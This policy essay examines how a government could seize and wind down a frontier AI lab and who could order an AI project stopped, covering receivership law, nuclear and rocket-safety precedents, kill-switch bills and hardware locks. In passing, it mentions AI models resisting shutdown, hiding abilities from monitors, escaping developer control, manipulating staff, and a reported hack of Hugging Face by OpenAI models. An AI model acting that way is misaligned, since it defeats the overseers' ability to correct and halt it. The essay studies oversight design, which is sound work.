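In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. Google responded by letting the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In February 2025, Google dropped its public promise not to use AI for weapons.

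The dispute returned in 2026. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements to provide AI for classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Google's contract allowed "any lawful government purpose" but included language against using the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human control.

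Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he tried to prevent the deal. He lobbied senior colleagues and drafted limits for government contracts, but Google signed without evaluating them. The deal went ahead even though Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. A Google director also left over the contracts, as Collins reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026).

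Two more researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned in October. Liguori, an engineer in London, had stopped work for a time in the spring by combining sick leave with vacation days, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). In BBC interviews summarized in Chinese in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), Kirsch said that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI, and Liguori said that her colleagues were afraid of retaliation. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

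These protests informed the public, but there is no sign they delayed any military work. Liguori had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, so the Pentagon did not obviously lose anyone it needed. It also had seven other suppliers. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits on military use was a much bigger obstacle than any resignation, and the Pentagon responded by finding other companies.

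If a government merged all the leading labs, it would have no other domestic supplier, so its researchers would have more power to slow the program by collectively refusing to work. But they would have to organize before the takeover. Afterwards, secrecy rules could keep them from learning how many colleagues agreed with them, as happened at Los Alamos, and the law might not protect anyone who told the public.

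### If AI systems do the research

Scientists who refuse to work will find it harder to slow a state program as AI takes over research. If a model has their rare skills, the government can run as many copies as its chips allow and could replace someone who resigns within minutes. Refusing after a takeover may also be too late, because a government that seizes a lab gets the model weights on the first day and may then have most of what it needs.

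In the example of the 40 researchers, suppose that AI systems do 80 percent of the difficult work without human help. Losing ten people then reduces output by 5 percent, and the delay falls from four months to about 19 days. But if the AI systems need human direction to proceed, losing a quarter of the people who direct them could still cause a four-month delay. The researchers with the most power to slow a project would be those who choose its goals or can tell whether a model's results are sound.

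Scientists would find it harder to hide slow work if managers could give the same task to an AI system and compare the results. Officials would also rely less on a scientist's discouraging forecast if they could ask a model for a second opinion. But officials without technical training would still need a trusted human expert to judge whether that opinion was reliable.

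## Could a takeover be designed to wind a project down?

Scientists inside a state project can rarely stop it, so a government that wanted to close a seized lab would need to write that aim into the law authorizing the takeover. Banking law offers a partial model. When a bank fails, an official called a receiver takes control and must settle its debts and close it. But American governments have mostly seized companies to keep them running.

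### What past seizures were for

In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, loaded freight cars were piling up on the way to the Atlantic ports. President Wilson took over the railroads and had them run as a single system. The government paid the owners rent based on their earlier profits, and Congress required it to return the lines within 21 months of the peace treaty. William McAdoo, who ran the railroads for Wilson, later asked for five more years. Congress refused, and the owners got their lines back in March 1920.

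In the Second World War the usual reason for a seizure was a strike. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen seizures in labor disputes, mostly of companies that made war materials. A 1943 law let the president take any plant or mine that might be useful to the war effort. According to the Independent Institute, President Truman seized 28 industrial properties between April 1945 and August 1946, including whole industries such as meatpacking.

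Seizing a headquarters did not always give the government control of the company. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, head of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office after he refused to deal with a union. Avery kept managing most of the business by telephone, and the government gave the company back in less than two weeks.

Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, to keep steel available for weapons despite a planned strike (*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, 1952). His commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on and run the mills for the United States, according to FindLaw. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because Congress had not authorized it.

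The government has halted work in an industry without seizing it. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close, to free miners and machinery for copper and other metals needed in the war. The owners kept their mines and later sued for compensation. They lost in 1958, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines.

These seizures are limited evidence about AI, because the officials who ordered them feared shortages and had no reason to close anything. But they gave American officials far more practice at running a seized business than at shutting one down.

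### How conservatorship and receivership work

The best-known modern takeovers are those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into securities and sell these to investors. Until July 2008 no law clearly covered what would happen if either company became insolvent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency* (2009). Congress then created a regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), and let it take over either company as a conservator, who preserves a troubled firm, or as a receiver, who liquidates a failed one. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*:

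1. The FHFA's director appoints the agency itself. There are twelve possible grounds, including insolvency, unsafe practices, hiding records and the consent of the company's board. The company has 30 days to ask a court to remove the agency.
2. The agency immediately gains all the powers of the company's directors, officers and shareholders. It can run the business, sell assets without anyone's consent and cancel burdensome contracts.
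3. Shareholders keep their shares under a conservator but lose their say in the company. Under a receiver they lose everything except a claim to any money left over.
4. A conservator normally goes on paying the company's debts. A receiver gives creditors at least 90 days to file claims, has 180 days to rule on each one, and pays them out of what the assets fetch.
5. A conservator "may" do what is necessary to make the company sound and preserve its assets. A receiver "shall" liquidate it.

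Even a receiver could not end the business of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, because Congress was willing to let the companies fail but wanted their work to continue. The law forbids a receiver to revoke a company's charter. The receiver would have to set up a successor that inherited the charter, and would then have two years, or five with extensions, to wind up the successor or sell most of its stock.

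### Eighteen years of temporary control

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as conservator on September 6, 2008, and recorded that each board had consented. The companies lost more that year than they had earned in the previous 37 years combined, according to the Supreme Court's *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, and later raised that limit. In return, it got a 10 percent annual dividend on its investment and the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company's ordinary shares for almost nothing.

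The companies could not afford the dividend they owed the Treasury, so they borrowed from the Treasury to pay it. By mid-2012 they had drawn $187 billion, $26 billion of which had gone back as dividends. That August the FHFA and the Treasury agreed that the companies would instead hand over all their net worth above a small reserve every quarter, an arrangement that became known as the net worth sweep. The housing market recovered, and from 2013 to 2016 the Treasury collected about $200 billion, at least $124 billion more than the old dividend would have brought in.

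Shareholders sued, arguing that a conservator who gave away the companies' profits was not conserving the companies. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2021, noting that the law lets the FHFA act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency", and so of the public the agency serves. The justices accepted that the sweep had kept the companies from rebuilding their capital and leaving government control, but found that it was not a disguised liquidation because the companies had continued to operate "at full steam".

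A similar clause in an AI law would let a conservator keep a lab running for almost any public purpose, including staying ahead of China.

The FHFA and the Treasury suspended the sweep in January 2021, but the companies were still in conservatorship in late 2026. That October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to deal with their ownership in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). The time to act in 2027 was already shrinking as attention turned to the 2028 election, according to *GSEs' futures to remain uncertain, possibly for years* (Finkelstein, 2026). By November the push to privatize the companies had collapsed (Pascus, 2026, *How the push to privatization fell apart*).

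The conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was meant to be temporary but has lasted 18 years, partly because the law set no deadline for ending it. The U.S. Treasury (2026) still describes its support as a way to keep the companies solvent while the administration and Congress decide how to change the system. Neither has a deadline for deciding, and a court normally cannot order the conservator to end the conservatorship.

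Releasing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from government control has also become expensive. In early 2026 the companies had a combined net worth of $179 billion, against a capital requirement of $328 billion, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance*. The Treasury's claim on them had reached $400 billion. Under the 2021 terms, that claim grows by a dollar for each dollar of net worth they add while rebuilding their capital. A president who released them would have to settle the claim, and would get the blame if mortgage rates rose. Experts warned in June that a badly handled exit could raise borrowing costs, CNN reported.

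Officials may also reasonably prefer an arrangement that works to an untested one, since the companies are profitable and the mortgage market depends on them. Critics have answered that the law required the FHFA either to restore the companies or to put them into receivership. *The Conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, a working paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, made that case six years into the conservatorships. Mark Calabria, who co-wrote it, became the FHFA's director in 2019. He wanted to end the conservatorships but had not done so by June 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. President Biden replaced him the same day.

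The same could easily happen to an AI lab under a conservator, because a law that gives the conservator powers but no duties does not solve the commitment problem.

### Laws that command an ending

An ordinary bank receivership is much faster. California regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, as receiver. First Citizens Bank bought most of the failed bank's loans and took on its deposits. Seventeen days after the closure, the branches opened as part of First Citizens, so customers could keep using them even though the old company was finished.

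Congress wrote a stricter law for large financial companies after the 2008 crisis. Under the "orderly liquidation authority" in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's must normally recommend a takeover. The Treasury secretary then consults the president and decides whether the company is failing and whether an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. If the company's directors object, the secretary petitions a federal court in secret. The takeover goes ahead if the judge doesn't rule within 24 hours.

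Several clauses of this law, as set out in the U.S. Code, push the receiver toward an ending:

- Every company in this kind of receivership "shall be liquidated", and no taxpayer money may go toward preventing it.
- The FDIC must determine that it is acting for the sake of financial stability and "not for the purpose of preserving" the company.
- The FDIC may not take shares in the company.
- The managers and directors responsible for the failure must go.
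- The receiver's appointment ends after three years. The FDIC can extend it by a year, and then by one more, but its head must certify to Congress each time that the extra time would bring a better return and protect the financial system. After that, only unfinished lawsuits can justify an extension.
- The FDIC must publish a report within 60 days and update it every quarter, and its inspector general audits the liquidation every six months.

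The deadline and the ban on shares matter most for AI, because the takeovers of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had neither. A receiver with no shares has less reason to want the company to grow. The ban would also rule out the kind of investment that, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*, US officials discussed with AI companies in June 2026.

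The legal scholar Thomas Merrill criticized the law before a House committee, saying that judges may review only two of the seven findings behind a takeover and that people can go to prison for up to five years for revealing the case (Merrill, 2013). If the government took over an AI lab, that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to learn that the takeover had begun, let alone whether it was ending. The government did not use the law in its first fifteen years, so nobody knows whether officials would keep to the deadline under pressure.

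| Type of control | Duty of the person in charge | Time limit | What happens to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatorship of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | May restore and preserve the company | None | It keeps running |
| Receivership of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | Must liquidate the company | Two to five years for the successor | A successor inherits the charter |
| Ordinary bank receivership | Must settle the bank's affairs at the lowest cost to the insurance fund | Two to five years if the FDIC sets up a temporary bank | Another bank usually takes it over |
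| Dodd-Frank liquidation | Must liquidate the company | Three to five years, or longer for lawsuits | Buyers take the parts worth having |

In all four cases, the useful part of the business normally survives. Congress designed these laws to remove failed owners and managers while banking and mortgage lending continued. Someone who wants to halt an AI project has nearly the opposite goal, which is to end the dangerous work whether or not the company survives.

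### Why an ordinary liquidation would spread the technology

None of these laws would cover a frontier lab. Dodd-Frank liquidation applies only to failing financial companies, and a company must generally earn at least 85 percent of its revenue from finance to count as one. A lab with a dangerous model might be solvent and growing quickly. Congress would have to pass a new law with a different trigger, such as a finding that the lab could not control its most capable system.

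It would also have to change what a receiver does with the assets. Receivers normally sell them for as much as they can get, to pay creditors. The highest bidder for a frontier model would probably be another lab that wanted to build on it. In the earlier example, the third American lab was five months behind the leader, and buying the leader's weights would let it catch up in an afternoon. A lab's receiver could also raise more money for creditors by selling the same weights to three buyers, whereas a bank's receiver can sell a loan only once.

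A ban on such sales would cause large losses for creditors and shareholders. In an invented example, a lab has debts of $70 billion, chips and buildings worth $40 billion, and weights and research worth $60 billion. An ordinary receiver would sell everything for $100 billion, pay the creditors in full and leave $30 billion for the shareholders. A receiver who had to destroy the weights and research would raise only $40 billion, so the creditors would lose $30 billion and the shareholders would get nothing.

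Congress could cover the missing $60 billion, but a government that had paid so much for a model would be tempted to use it. If Congress left the loss with investors instead, they would sue, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Lenders would also charge every lab more from the day the law passed, which might slow the whole industry a little before any takeover.

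### What a receiver would do with an AI lab

The receiver would first have to find every copy of the weights, including backups and any copies held by cloud companies that host the lab's models. Models already on sale could stay in use for a time, but the receiver would lock up the unreleased ones and eventually delete them. A team with the same code, data and chips could still train the deleted models again, but doing so would add months and great expense to a restart.

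Leased compute is harder to deal with. If the receiver cancelled the leases, the cloud companies would rent the chips to other labs, perhaps within weeks. If the receiver kept paying and left the chips idle, the bill could approach $40 billion a year for a lab spending at Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The receiver could safely release the chips only as part of a wider halt that also limited training at every other lab.

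The receiver could not stop researchers from resigning and joining a competitor. But a lab's employees cannot normally work for a competitor, so the receiver could try to keep them by offering full pay for a year or two to do safety research or nothing at all. A thousand researchers at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, far less than the idle chips. Some would still leave for higher pay or to keep building models.

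Customers would need time to move to other suppliers, and a hospital or a bank could be in real trouble if a model disappeared overnight. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, users mainly wanted the tools they had built around it to keep working, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. The receiver could keep the released models running for a fixed period. This would require engineers and chips and would bring in revenue, so it is the part of a wind-down most likely to continue indefinitely, as Fannie Mae's conservatorship has. Customers' money would also go to the lab's competitors as they switched.

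Research notes may be the most dangerous asset after the weights. They record which training methods worked and which failed, they take up little space, and a buyer could use them to avoid years of mistakes. They also contain evidence of what went wrong, which other labs and the public should see. The receiver would have to separate the two, and some pages would contain both. Creditors and courts might need other records for lawsuits. Federal agencies generally cannot destroy records without the National Archives' approval, so the law would have to authorize the deletion.

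### Duties for a receiver who must wind down

A law that bound the receiver to this work might contain the following duties. The time limits are only illustrative.

1. On the first day, stop all training of more capable models and all internal use of unreleased ones, and do not restart either.
2. Within 30 days, find every copy of the unreleased weights and lock them so that no one official can open them.
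3. Allow tests of a locked model's dangers, but no other use of it.
4. Never sell, license or lend the unreleased weights or the training methods to anyone, including other government agencies.
5. Give up chips only on terms that forbid their use for frontier training.
6. Keep released models running for existing customers for no more than 18 months, and pay the income to creditors.
7. Take no shares in the lab and no pay that depends on its revenue.
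8. Publish a report every three months on what remains and who has had access to it.
9. Delete the unreleased weights and the training methods within a year.
10. Leave after two years, and on the last day destroy any that remain.

The seventh, eighth and tenth duties closely resemble provisions in Dodd-Frank. The others have no real equivalent there, because a bank's receiver is supposed to find a buyer for anything valuable. The last duty applies if the receiver runs late. Without it, the unfinished models might return to the owners or pass to another agency when the receiver's term ended, and either could resume the work. Officials would probably resist the fourth duty most, since the military and the intelligence agencies would want the model for themselves.

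These duties would make the decision hard for the government to reverse. If researchers learned to control such a model 18 months later, or if China built one first, the United States would want back what it had discarded.

Hastings-Woodhouse has proposed related rules for a state-run AI project. Development would have to stop when the project crossed set risk thresholds, and staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new training runs. These rules are for pausing a project that is otherwise meant to continue, whereas a receiver's job would be to close it. Schneier and Sanders's plan to turn bankrupt labs into slower public laboratories is closer to a conservatorship, since the models would stay in use and some research would continue.

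### Who could change the duties?

Congress could amend any of them by passing another law, and no Congress can stop a later one from doing so. The House has already tried to amend Dodd-Frank. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis* describes a bill, passed by the House, that would have ended regulators' power to single out large non-bank companies for closer supervision and abolished the orderly liquidation authority. It never became law. An amendment at least requires a public vote in both chambers, which would give supporters of the halt a chance to fight it.

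A president could weaken the duties without any vote. After the 2021 ruling on the FHFA, a law could not stop the president from firing a receiver who was the sole head of an agency. The president could then appoint someone who interpreted testing a model's dangers broadly. Courts could correct this only if the wind-down law allowed lawsuits against a receiver who restarted the work. The law behind Fannie Mae's conservatorship, by contrast, mostly bars judges from interfering.

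It is unclear who would bring such a lawsuit. Federal courts normally hear lawsuits only from people who can show that a violation has harmed them. The lab's creditors and shareholders could probably show that, but many of them would be glad to see the lab running again. A person who only feared the model might not get a hearing, which is one reason to give an outside body the power to order a stop.

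The order of the deadlines may therefore matter more than how strict the wording is. A new Congress or a new receiver could lift a ban on training in a day, but neither could restore weights that the first receiver had deleted.

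## Can the power to stop a project be kept apart from the power to run it?

If the government keeps a seized project running, even only for safety research, the project will have a director whose job is to produce results, which makes the director a poor choice to decide when to stop it. Some proposals would therefore give the power to stop the project to someone else who gains nothing from its results. Nuclear regulators and rocket ranges already work this way, but most proposals for AI would not cover a project that the government itself ran.

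Whoever drafts such a law has to make four choices:

- Who can order a stop? It could be a regulator, a board, a judge or any member of staff.
- What triggers the power? It could be an accident, a test result, or the project's wish to start something new.
- Who can overrule the order, and how soon?
- What happens if nobody decides? If work may continue until somebody objects, silence means go. If work needs permission, silence means stop.

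The default when a board hasn't reached a decision matters because regulators are often short of staff and committees can deadlock. Suppose a board needs 60 days to review a training run that the project wants to start in 30. If the run can go ahead without a decision, it starts before the board has finished, and the director gains by answering the board's questions slowly. If the run needs the board's approval, the director has a strong reason to answer quickly.

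### What the nuclear regulator can't stop

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. The division that paid for safety research also developed new reactors, and its director gave priority to the breeder reactor. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own researchers said they doubted the emergency cooling systems of the reactors it was licensing. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Safety regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while research and weapons went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department three years later. Congress also wanted faster energy research because of the oil crisis.

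In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years.

Congress did not give the NRC the same power over all of the government's own reactors. The Energy Department can build and run reactors for its own programs without an NRC license because it does not count as a "person" under the Atomic Energy Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *How federal agencies are exercising reactor authority without the NRC*. The department may not use this exemption to supply an electric utility or to prove a design's commercial value. The Defense Department has more freedom. With the president's authorization, it can build reactors for military purposes and sell some of the power, as long as the sales are incidental.

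Much therefore depends on how an agency describes a reactor's purpose. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists powering a classified data center among the uses that can count as military. Both departments are now using their exemptions to move faster, and a 2025 executive order requires the Defense Department to have a reactor running at a domestic base by September 30, 2028.

Congress could easily repeat this pattern with AI by creating a strict regulator for companies and exempting federal agencies. If the government then seized a lab, the regulator would lose authority over it.

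In 1988, nuclear weapons plants got their own outside watchdog, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Energy Department must let the board into its plants and answer its recommendations, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the department does not have to accept them.

Self-regulation can work. One director is responsible for both building the U.S. Navy's reactors and keeping them safe, and by the Navy's account none has ever had an accident. But the Navy itself would lose a submarine and its crew if a reactor were unsafe, so the director's two duties rarely conflict. And no one expects the director to ask whether the Navy should have reactors at all.

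### Rockets and the space shuttle

When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, its two booster rockets flew on. An Air Force range safety officer blew them up by radio 37 seconds later, before they could threaten people below. Range safety officers work for the launch site, not for the rocket's owner. Before each flight, engineers set limits on where the rocket may go. If the rocket crosses a limit, the officer destroys it without asking the launch director, however valuable the cargo. On many rockets, an onboard computer now makes this decision.

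A rocket's position is easy to measure, though, and a rocket that has crossed the line has usually failed already, so the owner loses little when it is destroyed. An AI project, by contrast, might look most successful at the moment someone needs to stop it.

The mechanism for stopping a project also has to work. SpaceX lost control of its Starship rocket on the first full test flight in April 2023, and the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up after its safety system fired the explosives meant to destroy it. Anyone with the power to stop an AI project would need to rehearse the shutdown, including finding backup copies of the model.

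NASA's safety organization failed in a different way. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the damage, but managers did not pursue their requests. On February 1 the shuttle broke up during reentry, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff attended the important meetings but were passive. The shuttle program paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. Its managers were trying to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and some had a screensaver that counted down to the date. They also made engineers show that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

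The investigators wanted an independent engineering authority funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. An AI safety team whose budget depended on the project's director would have the weakness they were trying to remove.

### A board inside a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote her design specifically for a government-run project. The board would have to approve a model at four points: before the main training run, after it, before staff use the model in their own work, and whenever the model gets access to new systems, data or compute. Each time, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. Approval would require more than a simple majority, so silence or deadlock would block the step.

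Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run at once by contacting a duty officer, who would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. The person who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. Less urgent concerns would go through the dissent channel, which would follow the NRC's in having a three-person panel review the complaint, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command.

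A saboteur could abuse the power to pause, and honest staff would sometimes use it by mistake. If each of 1,000 people had a one in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, the project should expect about one false alarm a month. The quick review matters because these pauses would delay the project only slightly if each lasted an hour, but substantially if each lasted a week.

The president could also order a halt. But the board would judge only technical safety, while other officials would decide how to use the AI and whether to negotiate with a rival. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that these roles are hard to separate, because fear of falling behind could affect how much risk the board tolerates. Under the rule for continuing or stopping, the board is supposed to judge only c, but its members will also have heard about r.

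### Bills written for companies

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that members of both parties introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23, citing an incident in which OpenAI models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

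The secretary would first have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million in damage. It could also be a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Behavior during structured testing would not count, so an alarming test result could not trigger an order by itself. The bill's list of possible orders does not mention training.

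The company could appeal the secretary's order, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the appeal would fail. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, which is less than a fifth of what Anthropic was spending each day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

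The bill would probably not bind a state-run project. It covers only organizations that offer a model to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary could widen that definition, but the bill separately exempts anyone who operates a model only for non-commercial use. If the government seized a lab and cut off its customers, the bill would therefore no longer cover the lab.

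S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill on testing advanced models, would let the government block a release but not order a project to stop. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI praised the bill as a first step but wanted developers to disclose information before training a model or using it internally.

The bill imposes duties on a "person" who develops AI for commerce, and courts normally presume that this word in a federal law does not include the federal government. Even if the word did include the government here, the Energy Department might be testing its own work, because it runs 17 national laboratories that would be natural places for a state AI project. The testing program would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

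In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

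The judge would decide "without deference" to the department and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever could. He also said that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on any other agency suspending a model.

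In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the government should be able to stop a model first and debate it afterwards, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. He adds that the government already did this with Fable 5, but without a proper procedure.

The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June suggests a compromise, in which an agency facing an imminent catastrophe might impose a temporary stop. The stop could take effect without a court's approval, but it would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

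Neither version would be much use against a government project, because the framework is meant for companies. Even if Congress extended it to the government, the Commerce Department would have to sue another part of the same administration, and the president could tell it not to.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the government even less power. A federal testing center would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI does, however, want federal agencies to keep frontier models off their own computers unless the models have had a recognized safety evaluation. That rule would affect a state project only by requiring an evaluation.

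| Proposal | Who could order a stop? | What would trigger it? | If nobody decides | Would it bind a state-run project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | The board, the president or, briefly, any technical staff | A planned new step, a danger threshold or a staff member's alarm | Stop | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | An incident outside testing | Go, but an order stands once given | Probably not |
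| S. 2938 | Nobody; the law bars release | Failure to cooperate with testing | Go, once the developer has cooperated | Probably not |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent catastrophe | Go | In practice, no |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | None | Go | Only through a ban on unevaluated models |

### A president who controls both sides

Suppose Congress creates Hastings-Woodhouse's board and the board rejects a training run. The president thinks China is about to pull ahead and wants the run to start. The project's director and the guards at the data center answer to the president, who could tell them to proceed.

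Government lawyers might supply a justification for running a project that the law only allows the government to stop. In a secret memorandum of August 2002, the Justice Department argued that the law against torture could not restrict how the president conducted a war. The department withdrew the memorandum two years later, after it leaked.

Laws can bind the government's own secret facilities. In June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. The company that ran it for the Energy Department later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes, including violations of federal hazardous waste law. The plant stopped making the parts in 1989 and never resumed.

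The same waste law lets a president exempt a federal site for a year at a time in the "paramount interest of the United States". Workers from a secret Air Force base at Groom Lake, Nevada, sued in 1994 over the burning of toxic waste. President Clinton exempted the base the next year, and later presidents renewed the exemption.

A similar national-interest exemption in an AI law would probably defeat the law when it mattered most, since a president who feared China would invoke it. But leaving out the exemption might only tempt the president to ignore the law, while a formal exemption at least creates a record that Congress can challenge.

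Adding more checks helps only if no single person can override them all. If three checks each had a 40 percent chance of failing, and their failures were independent, all three would fail about 6 percent of the time. If they failed only when the president overrode all three with the same order, all three would fail 40 percent of the time.

### Ways to put the power out of a president's reach

Fixed terms would slow a president who tried to capture a board. Suppose a training run needs four votes from a board of five, and each independent member has an even chance of approving it. The board would then approve the run about 19 percent of the time. The chance rises to 31 percent if one member always votes yes, 50 percent if two do, 75 percent if three do and 100 percent if four do. If one seat came open each year, a president who filled each with someone who always votes yes would need two years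 to raise the chance to 50 percent.

The NRC's five members have staggered terms of this kind, and the law lets a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But President Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving any of these reasons. That year the Supreme Court also let him remove members of several other independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals. Congress can no longer rely on fixed terms alone.

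Even if the president could fire the board, the law could make a halt the default by requiring four yes votes to approve a run, rather than four-fifths of the members present. If the president fired the board, nobody could then approve a run until the Senate confirmed replacements.

**Control of funds** also means that a project stops if Congress does nothing, at least in principle, because an agency cannot legally spend money that Congress has not provided. In 1985 the Air Force destroyed a satellite with a missile fired from a fighter jet. Congress then barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, and the program ended in 1988. Congress could similarly release money for each large AI training run only after a board had approved that run.

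When Congress refused most of the money President Trump wanted for a border wall in 2019, he took billions from military budgets, and the Supreme Court let the work continue during the lawsuits. Moving money secretly would be easier in a classified project. Congress also often extends the previous year's budget when it can't agree on a new one, which would keep an existing project going.

**Courts** have judges a president cannot fire, but they are slow and often defer to the executive on national security. They took months to decide Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and a training run could finish in that time. A court would be more useful if the run could not start until the case ended.

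**Physical control of compute** could stop a project even if officials disobeyed a judge. Two American missile officers must turn their keys together to launch, so neither can act alone. But both obey the president, so an AI version would have to give the second key to someone outside the president's command.

For example, chips might need a license that expired every 30 days and that only the board could renew. According to a RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, such chips are possible but several years away. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a proposal whose backers think they could build a convincing prototype of a programmable version in about 18 months. A government that held the chips could eventually break the locks or buy chips without them. If that took six months, Congress and the public would have that long to object, provided they knew about it.

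**A foreign key holder** is the only one of these that no American president could dismiss or command. A partial precedent is the 60 American Thor nuclear missiles that Britain hosted between 1959 and 1963. A British officer held the key that launched a missile and an American officer held the key that armed its warhead, so neither government could use the weapons alone. But the two countries were allies, and each had other nuclear weapons it could use without the other's consent.

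An ally that held a key needed to restart an American AI project might give in to pressure from Washington. China would not give in, but it might refuse to let the work resume even after researchers had learned to do it safely. An international agency could be more neutral, though its members would bring their own rivalries, as the Baruch Plan's negotiators found. The fairest arrangement would be for the United States and China each to hold a key to the other's largest data centers, so that neither could restart alone. Either country could still seize its own data centers and break the locks, but the other would find out as soon as its key stopped working.
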